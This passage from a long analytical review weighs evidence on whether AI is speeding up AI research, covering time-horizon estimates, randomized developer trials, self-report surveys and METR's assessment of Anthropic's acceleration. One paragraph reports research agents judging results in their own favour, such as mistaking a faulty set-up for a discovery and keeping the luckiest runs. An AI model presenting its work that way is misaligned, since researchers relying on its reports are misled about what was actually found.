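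Naam further argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. OpenAI's own percentages allow a rough check. Taking three and six hours as the middle of the two bands and fitting METR's type of curve through them gives these time horizons for unaided work:

| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
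|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% row is a long extrapolation from tasks of two hours or more, but it comes close to Naam's 12 minutes and shows the same slow growth. The 50% row shows faster growth, with an implied doubling time of about five months, though this is still slower than METR's latest 3.6 months. The gap also looks smaller in the 50% row. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on METR's tasks is 40 hours, it is about 17 times as long as the one inside OpenAI.

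The results depend so much on the chosen reliability level because OpenAI's agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold for tasks of four to eight hours and 2.9-fold for tasks of two to four hours. Many of the remaining failures seem to be caused by something other than task length.

Impossible tasks are one candidate explanation, and Naam responds to this objection among others. METR tries to use tasks that somebody can complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work, or drop a job halfway because priorities have changed. If 15% of tasks can't succeed for these reasons, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That raises the required odds of success on those tasks from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. If each doubling of task length halves the odds, the 80% time horizon becomes a quarter as long, while the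 50% time horizon shrinks by just 30%.

The two measures also differ in what they count as an hour and as a success. METR times people who are new to the project, while a laboratory's estimate may be closer to the time an experienced colleague would need. If that colleague works three times as fast, a task METR rates at 40 hours would be rated at about 13 inside OpenAI, and a 17-fold gap shrinks to about sixfold. METR's agents work unsupervised. At OpenAI, a researcher may step in to save time even when the agent would have recovered by itself, and the task then no longer counts as unaided.

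Naam also considers the objection that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong starting point. The benchmark side of the comparison comes from converting that index into METR's hours, and many of the resulting task lengths are beyond what METR can measure well. A third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would be of little use for judging its progress. The evidence on this is mixed. Fable 5.2 succeeded on about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, but the previous version, Fable 5.1, only tied with Astra on Epoch AI's staff tasks. Naam asks Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's, which would settle the matter better than arguing about indices.

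Naam is right that a one-week time horizon doesn't mean AI can take over a week of a researcher's job. The factor of 33 is less certain, because it combines the difficulty of real work with the effects of impossible requests, human interruptions and a different way of counting hours. It would also be smaller at 50% reliability. A constant 17-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 15 months at METR's latest doubling time, and by longer if AI continues to improve more slowly on real work, as the table suggests.

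### Fast growth from a low level

| Test | Who judges | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Comparison with a professional's work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Rubric for employees | 65% of items, no model good enough (October 2026) | No model good enough (November 2026) |
| InnovationEval | Gain over an existing method | None | 15% of the human gain |
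| METR's unpublished problem | Insights found | 2 of 5 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4 of 5 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| OpenAI, four-to-eight-hour tasks | Unaided success | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

On every test with a clear earlier result, the later result is much better. This is evidence against the view that progress is confined to benchmarks that companies train for, but it does not show that AI is causing the progress.

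The levels of success are harder to reconcile with the strongest version of "within months", in which AI takes over research almost at once. If the odds of success inside OpenAI keep rising as they did from March to October, agents will finish 80% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in about September 2027. This projection is weak because it rests on two data points, and impossible tasks may keep the figure below 80% for longer. Even at 80%, people would still choose the tasks, and each would take no more than a day's work. A laboratory could be working much faster by then without having automated its research.

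Task length alone does not explain the failures. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty in Slay the Spire, a strategy game that requires long runs of connected decisions. The game has a clear winning condition, whereas agents in the research tests had to judge for themselves whether an experiment meant anything, and they often judged in their own favour. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty set-up for a discovery, and Fable 5 kept the luckiest of its runs.

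However, a job can be hard for AI agents even when its results are easy to check. Code that runs a model for users can be tested for whether it works and how fast it is, yet OpenAI's agents finished only a quarter of such tasks without help. Demanding engineering inside a large existing system is evidently still hard for them. Reinforcement learning may fix that. Judgment about which result to believe is harder to train because no computer can score it, and a laboratory that automated everything else would still need people to make those judgments.

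## Trials and surveys of people working with AI

Most work with AI still involves a person, who may get a stuck agent working again or waste hours trying. To measure uplift, researchers need to know how long the same work would have taken without AI. They can't observe this directly, because a person can do a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it.

The easiest way to estimate AI's effect is to compare a team's output before and after it adopts AI, but the staff, the projects and how well everyone knows them may also change over those months. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead too, because early adopters may have been more productive to begin with (a selection effect). Random assignment deals with both problems. If a coin flip decides who gets AI, or which tasks a person does with it, only AI and chance can explain a difference in the results,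 and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial of social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. In March 2026 the company recruited the researchers, gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. It also followed about 250 researchers who already used agents by choice. These early adopters produced more research than non-adopters, and an AI grader rated their work higher. The researchers randomly given Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they didn't submit or post any more papers. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would therefore have suggested that the agents caused a gain in output that the randomized groups did not show.

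Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so more papers may still follow. The trial also probably understates what regular use would do, because only slightly more of the group with free access used AI for data analysis (42%, compared with 35% of the control group). Still, Anthropic sells Claude Code and had no commercial reason to publicise a flat result.

### Slower with AI in early 2025

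The best-known trial in programming is now out of date, because it tested models from early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code and the developers had worked on them for five years.

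Each developer listed real bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not make them look more productive just by adding lines of code or splitting one task into several.

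The result is a percentage change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means that AI saved time, and a positive number means that tasks took longer with AI. The numbers measure changes in time rather than speed, so −50% means that tasks took half as long and the developer worked twice as fast.

Developers in the trial took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer), which means they worked about 0.84 times as fast. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%.

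Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to find out what caused the slowdown. They considered 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear on the other nine. The slowdown persisted when they analysed the data in other ways, so they doubted that the design of the experiment had caused most of it. But many of the factors they found were specific to this kind of work. For example, someone who has spent five years on a project knows things about it that nobody has written down, and an AI model that lacks this knowledge is less useful to them.

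The interval covers the uncertainty within this trial, not how much the result would change with other developers and projects. The forum post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimated that variation from how widely results differ among trials of similar questions in medicine and economics. It gave a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed people down on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 4 for someone who started at even odds. On one set of assumptions, the average effect could have been anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. So even in mid-2025, the trial was only modest evidence about programming in general.

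### Why earlier trials found gains

Several earlier trials had found that AI helped. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, freelancers with the tool finished a programming task in 56% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%). *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with METR's result and points out that the Copilot task was standardised and self-contained. The task was to build a very basic web server, a kind of program that appears many times in a model's training data.

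*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, in which a total of 4,867 developers did their real work. Each company gave a randomly chosen group an assistant that suggested code. Developers using it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3%, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

These results can all be right, because the trials differed in their participants, measures and tools. Less experienced developers gained more from AI in both the Copilot trial and the company trials, while METR recruited experts. A company that counts completed tasks will see a gain if AI leads people to break their work into smaller pieces, but METR's design rules that out. The assistants in the company trials suggested completions, while METR's developers could also use an early agent. So a gain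 of 26% followed by a loss of 19% doesn't mean that AI tools got worse.

Studies of coding assistants measure productivity in such different ways that averaging their results would make little sense. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed this research and counted 187 indicators of productivity, with a single study typically using about five. They concluded that AI can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every context.

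### The tasks missing from the follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported on 57 developers, 143 repositories (project codebases) and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed relative to no AI |
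|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

The speed-up of around 20% therefore comes from only ten people, and both of the new intervals include the possibility of no effect. The new recruits also gained less, which is odd because they worked on smaller and newer projects, where AI should help more. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could be chance, but the two groups may also have left out different kinds of work.

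METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had come to dislike working without AI. More of them refused to take part in a study that would make them do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to agree. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

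Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer keeps those two out of a trial, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of only 5%.

Other problems push the estimate in different directions.

| Problem | Effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|
| Enthusiasts decline to take part | Too low |
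| Developers withhold tasks where AI helps most | Too low |
| Developers abandon tasks they must do by hand | Probably too low, if these are the slowest ones |
| Developers run agents while doing other work | Too low if they count the waiting time, too high if they count too little of their own |
| Work done with AI differs in quality | Either way |
| Developers have lost practice at working without AI | Too high compared with developers before AI |

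The last problem comes from the forum post *cyborg evals*, which argues that engineers who depend on AI are now much slower without it than engineers used to be. If so, the trial would correctly measure what those engineers would lose without their tools, but it would overstate how much more they produce than they did before AI, which is the comparison that matters for acceleration.

METR judges that the selection problems dominate and that its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also thinks, partly from conversations with participants, that developers were getting more out of AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The missing tasks and people were a minority, which limits the bias on the average. However, the missing people are the heaviest users of AI, and they resemble AI laboratory staff more than the remaining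 developers do.

Random assignment can't fix this, because the developers made their choices before it took place. METR considered assigning whole developers to work with or without AI. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Paying more for a shorter, more intensive trial might persuade reluctant developers. Another option was to give everyone the same task.

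### One model against another

METR tried the last of these in a pilot that also avoided asking anyone to work without AI. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people working with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

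The pilot can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. Its results are consistent with each of the following cases. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.3 times as fast at this task as they would be alone, Fable 5 makes them about 2.3 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 doubles their speed, Fable 5 makes them about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them to 0.9 times their speed alone, Fable 5 makes them only about 1.6 times as fast.

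The 1.8 figure also doesn't mean that people with Fable 5 got 1.8 times as much done by the end of the day. Once someone has made a program much faster, further gains are usually harder to find, so the second half of the day may have added little. The task suits AI especially well because a computer can time the program after every change. METR published the result as an unpolished note with less review than its full studies.

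Still, the pilot supports the narrower view that model improvements in 2026 made at least some research engineering faster. It tested people on an AI research task, nobody could pick a task that favoured one model, and the better result came with the newer model.

A natural experiment suggests that the benefit may be much smaller in ordinary work. On 12 June 2026, three days after users got access to Fable 5, a US export control directive cut them off for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. In the first group, the share of code changes made with Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%. The share of their changes merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

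The government's decision serves as a substitute for random assignment, because the developers did not choose when to lose the model. But they had chosen to use it, so Hua has to assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Hua also measured the share of changes merged, which had little room to rise because the developers were already merging about 93% before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019 changes, developers had merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, and people who approve their own code will merge it however long it took to write, so the merge rate would not show whether they were working faster.

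On a more revealing measure, the number of changes, the Fable 5 users opened 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, although Hua had no reliable control group for this measure. In a separate comparison of six model upgrades, developers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more changes a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. If each upgrade had nearly doubled the speed of ordinary programming, some of that gain should have appeared as more merged changes, unless people used the time saved to make larger changes, improve quality or stop work early.

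The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Hua compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, and looked at whatever work people were doing rather than at one demanding task. Together, the studies suggest that a better model can save a lot of time on a well-defined technical problem without much changing how many pieces of work people finish.

### What happens after the first task

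A trial that measures only how long it takes to get working code may miss drawbacks that appear later. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested for these in *(Im)Paired Programming*, giving 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned students to one of two assistants, both using GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

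Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot, and the agent group's advantage mostly disappeared. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the better code the agent group started with, that group did worse than the others.

This matters less at a company whose staff always have an agent available, because the agent can add the next feature too, but it matters more when people have to review AI's work or find a fault that the agent can't. The students also used a 2025 model on a small project, so the trial shows that the drawback exists but not how large it is for professionals today.

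Agents can also fail to help from the start. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days on which a company's robotics developers did programming tasks with and without an agent. On the first day they finished 3 of 12 tasks with the agent and 9 of 12 without AI. On the second day they finished 1 of 9 with the agent and 5 of 9 without AI. By then, their main difficulty had shifted from the agent's errors to explaining the task to it. The developer with the most AI experience completed the only successful agent task that day, while the most experienced robotics engineer completed none. With so few people, one person's bad day could change the totals considerably. But the result is a reason not to assume that an uplift measured in web programming or AI research applies to every kind of software.

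A larger trial could separate these influences. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett, 2026) is a registered plan to give participants different levels of AI access and test whether the benefit depends on their knowledge of coding, their experience with AI and other abilities. Some tasks will give the requirements as an interview transcript, which is closer to how a client describes what they want. The same models will also attempt every task alone, which would show how much the person adds. A trial that only compares people with and without AI can't measure that.

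### What people report about themselves

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI. In the survey METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median speed gain of 3 times and a median gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question about value was worded. Earlier that month, METR had distinguished uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value to explain how such figures can diverge.

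A hypothetical researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other 10 building interactive charts that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Uplift on the old tasks is 40/30, or about 1.3. Uplift on the new mix of tasks is 3.5, because the week's work would have taken 140 hours without AI. If the charts are worth as much as 15 hours of the old analysis, the value of the week's work has risen from the equivalent of 40 hours of that analysis to 55, or to about 1.4 times what it was. All three figures are correct, but only the last measures how much more the researcher contributes.

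The same problem affects estimates of time savings based on records of what agents did. In February 2026 METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff and treated the result as an upper bound on the productivity gain. Someone reading a transcript can estimate how long the charts would have taken by hand, but can't easily tell whether anyone would have made them otherwise.

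Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined the responses of seven people who gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. It could inspect public work from two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of another two and lacked enough information on two more. It thought the seventh person's agents really were doing an impressive amount of work, though the gain was probably greater in quantity than in value. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or it may have led them to underestimate their gains.

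The sample also makes the survey's results less certain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and people with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer a long survey about it.

METR's 2025 trial both timed developers and asked them how much time AI saved, so its results could be used to correct the survey, but the corrected figure depends on how the developers' error is measured. They believed that tasks took 80% of the usual time with AI, but the tasks actually took 119%. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.80, or about 1.5, which is also an error of 39 percentage points of time.

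| Reported gain | Corrected by a factor of 1.5 | Corrected by 39 points of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.9 times | 0.9 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |

In the last row, someone who reports working 3 times as fast believes that tasks take 33% of the old time. Adding 39 percentage points gives 72%, or 1.4 times as fast. The trial doesn't show which correction is better, and the choice makes a large difference when the reported gain is large.

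The size of the original error is also uncertain, because the trial's interval of +2% to +39% means the factor could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.7. The estimate came from 16 people, fewer than half of whom had used Cursor before, judging how long they had spent on programming tasks. Survey respondents had to imagine a month of work without AI, and most were answering about value as well as time. Their errors could be smaller, because a real threefold gain is hard to mistake for a slowdown, or larger, because someone supervising several agents may find it harder to judge what each hour of attention produced.

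The 2025 gap is therefore a good reason not to take self-reports at face value, but a poor guide to exactly how much to discount them. A reported value gain of 1.4 times could mean no gain, while a reported speed gain of 3 times probably reflects some real time saving, at least on the tasks that people now choose to do.

Changes in the answers may be more reliable than their level. On one question, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, that factor cancels out and the value of their work with AI rose by about half in a year. But respondents gave the 2025 and 2026 figures at the same time, so the 2025 figure depends on memory, and people who have just started using a much better tool may remember the old one as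 worse than it was.

Another kind of evidence is what people will give up to keep using AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR gives this little weight, because nobody had to pay and because the employer, not the worker, gets most of the value of extra output. The developers who turned down paid work in METR's second trial did give up money, but speed may not have been their only reason. When METR asked one developer from the first trial to join the second, the developer wanted to help but felt torn, explaining, "I really like using AI!" People can also be wrong about how much time AI saves them, as the developers in the first trial were. A strong preference for AI may therefore show only that it makes work more pleasant or less tiring, not faster.

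METR recommends that AI companies ask managers and productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, instead of relying on employees' estimates of their own speed. It also suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that the salary question is no longer hypothetical. To its knowledge, only the early-2025 trial has compared people's estimates of their speed with measured times for the same work, so nobody has yet measured how far users of current agents misjudge their own speed.

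## How fast research is moving inside Anthropic

A laboratory can find out whether its research has sped up by measuring how quickly its models improve, rather than by asking staff how fast they work. Anthropic uses this test in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of more capable models.

### A threshold of two

The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. An expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, so Anthropic can meet the first condition before a full year of fast progress has passed.

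Anthropic's early evidence on this question came largely from its staff. In an earlier system card (the document a company publishes about a new model), heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. *wunan's Shortform* relayed the objection that if those answers were right, even the most aggressive scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, had underestimated progress.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff put their uplift from Claude Mythos Preview at about 4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average in informal polls about the company's best internal model was about 12. Staff voted in the October polls by adding emoji reactions to a chat message. People excited about a new model may have been more likely to vote, and a few large answers can pull up an average. If nine in ten voters chose 5 and the tenth chose 75, the average would be 12. METR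 treated these polls as very loose evidence.

In May 2026, METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR replied that the survey was weak evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that matters more in a small survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

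METR also found that Anthropic had considered whether AI could take over research completely, but had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up a great deal before that. Anthropic did have relevant data, however. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions private evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

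Anthropic addressed acceleration in its next risk report, in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It still rated the risk from automated research as low. A blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests. Once that happens, a company can no longer argue that a model is safe by pointing to the tasks it fails, so the pace of progress becomes more important evidence.

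Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but could plausibly exceed 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

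### Eleven weeks of access

METR based that review on a much larger investigation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

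The data covered staffing, AI usage, the computing power used for each kind of training, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work and a forecast of how a future model would perform. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. It also learned when each one became available to most employees. Those dates make it possible to place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones, which outsiders can't do from public launches.

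*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. During the investigation, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The company has conflicting incentives, because fast progress appeals to investors but a warning about self-improving AI may invite regulation.

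### About twice the old pace

In an assessment published on 5 November, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. That range reflects METR's judgment of all the evidence rather than a statistical calculation, although Mowshowitz labels it a confidence interval.

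The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 puts the earlier trend at about 15 points a year.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Building an index requires an assumption about how much harder the hardest tasks are than the rest. The larger the assumed gap, the more points the newest models gain for the same results. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores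 alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

The result also depends heavily on where Anthropic stood in late 2025. With models from all developers included, METR's estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A small error in the score at the turning point would be enough to inflate the acceleration. Suppose AECI rose by 24 points over the 19 months of the baseline and by 29 in the following year. If the score at the turning point was 4 points too low, the true gains were 28 and 25 points. The earlier rate becomes about 18 points a year, and the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4. A temporary slump before October 2025 would inflate the acceleration in a similar way, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic did have a relatively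 slow stretch then.

### Unreleased models and a second index

Some of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that outsiders can't test. Judging by the public models alone, Anthropic may have made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible, because their capabilities keep rising steeply after the jump.

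dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and accepts that a jump alone doesn't fit. A jump plus a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well, though. For a forecaster this matters more than the choice between 1.9 and 2, because a one-off jump adds nothing to the following year's progress.

An error in the newest model's score would have a limited effect on the estimate. If Anthropic had overstated the score by 3 points, the trend would fall from 29 points a year to about 26, and the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already put the figure at about 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku model, before the latest internal models raised it.

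Epoch AI's own index shows a much smaller acceleration. The top score among Anthropic's released models rose from 130 points in June 2024 to 150 in November 2025, or about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 by October 2026, a rate of 15 to 17 points a year depending on its exact release date, which is 10–20% faster. An estimate from so few models is crude, but an error of a point or two would not make it a doubling.

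The two indices roughly agree up to October 2025 and diverge after that. Unreleased models can explain only part of the gap. In two cases dprkay identified, an internal model was just 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of a public model from the same date, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of benchmarks and how each index spaces the hardest tasks. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that Anthropic is improving quickly, but weaker evidence that its pace has doubled.

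Training for benchmarks could widen that gap. If Anthropic had begun to train its models harder on the kinds of task AECI contains, the index would rise faster than the models' general ability. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes its models less than its rivals do, which would make this less likely. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 succeeded on about twice as many paid freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, so its gains extend beyond programming tests. METR also saw measurements from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. These are harder to inflate by practising on test-like tasks, but readers can't see what they were.

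METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities, so the pace on less clearly specified work has to be assessed separately. Public models did badly when Kinniment and colleagues had them design evaluations, and Naam found agents at OpenAI and Google far behind projections based on benchmarks. Neither result shows how fast Anthropic's models are improving at such work, because a model can perform poorly and still be improving quickly.

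METR's number is still relevant to AI research because much of it is well specified. A researcher who wants a training program to run faster can give the job to an agent and time the result. Someone still has to choose which idea to test in the next large experiment, and faster programming gives them more ideas to choose from.

### Separating AI from more chips

The faster pace could have causes other than AI. Larger training runs are one possible cause, but Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

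Simple arithmetic shows why METR could be so confident. Suppose training compute normally quadruples each year and supplies a third of all progress, with better algorithms supplying the rest. For training compute alone to double total progress, its contribution would have to become four times as large, so compute would have to quadruple four times in a year, a 256-fold increase. If it normally supplied half of all progress, it would still have to grow 64-fold. Anthropic could hardly have hidden an increase of that size from evaluators who had its training records.

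That leaves better algorithms and training methods, which Anthropic could have found faster because of AI, extra staff, more experiments or a lucky discovery. METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

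The timing makes that guess harder to assess. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at only 20–40%, which by Greenblatt's formula speeds up progress by 7–14%, so AI can't explain most of a doubling that began that October. If the pace then stayed level for a year while AI's contribution grew, the contribution from other causes must have shrunk at about the same rate. That could happen because a new training method can bring large gains that soon run out. The pace may also have risen during the year, which a single straight line wouldn't show.

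Anthropic's researchers did not agree on why research had sped up. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause, but Cotra doubts that any number of new staff could have sped up research this much. Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training.

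### The dispute over experiment compute

The researcher's account of trying more ideas also supports the leading rival explanation for the acceleration, which is that Anthropic had more compute for experiments. Every extra experiment needs chips, and Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experiment compute. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would fall below half if Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to the uplift.

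Tadepalli also doubts the reported uplift because of the trades it would imply. A formula he borrows from Greenblatt implies that a company whose researchers work 7 times as fast with AI should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. If the uplift were 12, the company should prefer losing about 95% of its experiment compute to losing those models. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject such trades. The median OpenAI researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount to have the newest models instead of GPT-5.2.

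The wording of a poll may also inflate its answers. Tadepalli thinks people will say they are 12 times as productive but would hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive, although the two mean the same thing. He gives the example of his own review of METR's report, which he wrote in eight hours using AI and which would otherwise have taken a full working week. He doesn't think this fivefold gain applies to the rest of his job.

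Cotra takes the polls more seriously because they agree with a separate calculation that sustaining a doubled pace requires an uplift of about 10. But that calculation leaves out any unusual growth in experiment compute. If Tadepalli is right about the chips, the required uplift would be lower, and the agreement with the polls would be a coincidence.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models have caught up with the leading public models, although Google's figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI were by far the most important cause of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is modest evidence, as Tadepalli partly accepts. A rival can catch up by other means, and Anthropic may have better models that it hasn't released.

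Anthropic could largely settle the dispute by publishing how much compute it used for experiments in October 2025 and October 2026. Until it does, the evidence that AI contributed substantially is good, but the 80% figure is much less secure than the finding that progress sped up. The cause also matters for policy, because if extra experiments produced much of the acceleration, a limit on research compute would slow it more than METR's estimate suggests.

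### What readers can conclude from a redacted assessment

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether important findings depended on it. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had been most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

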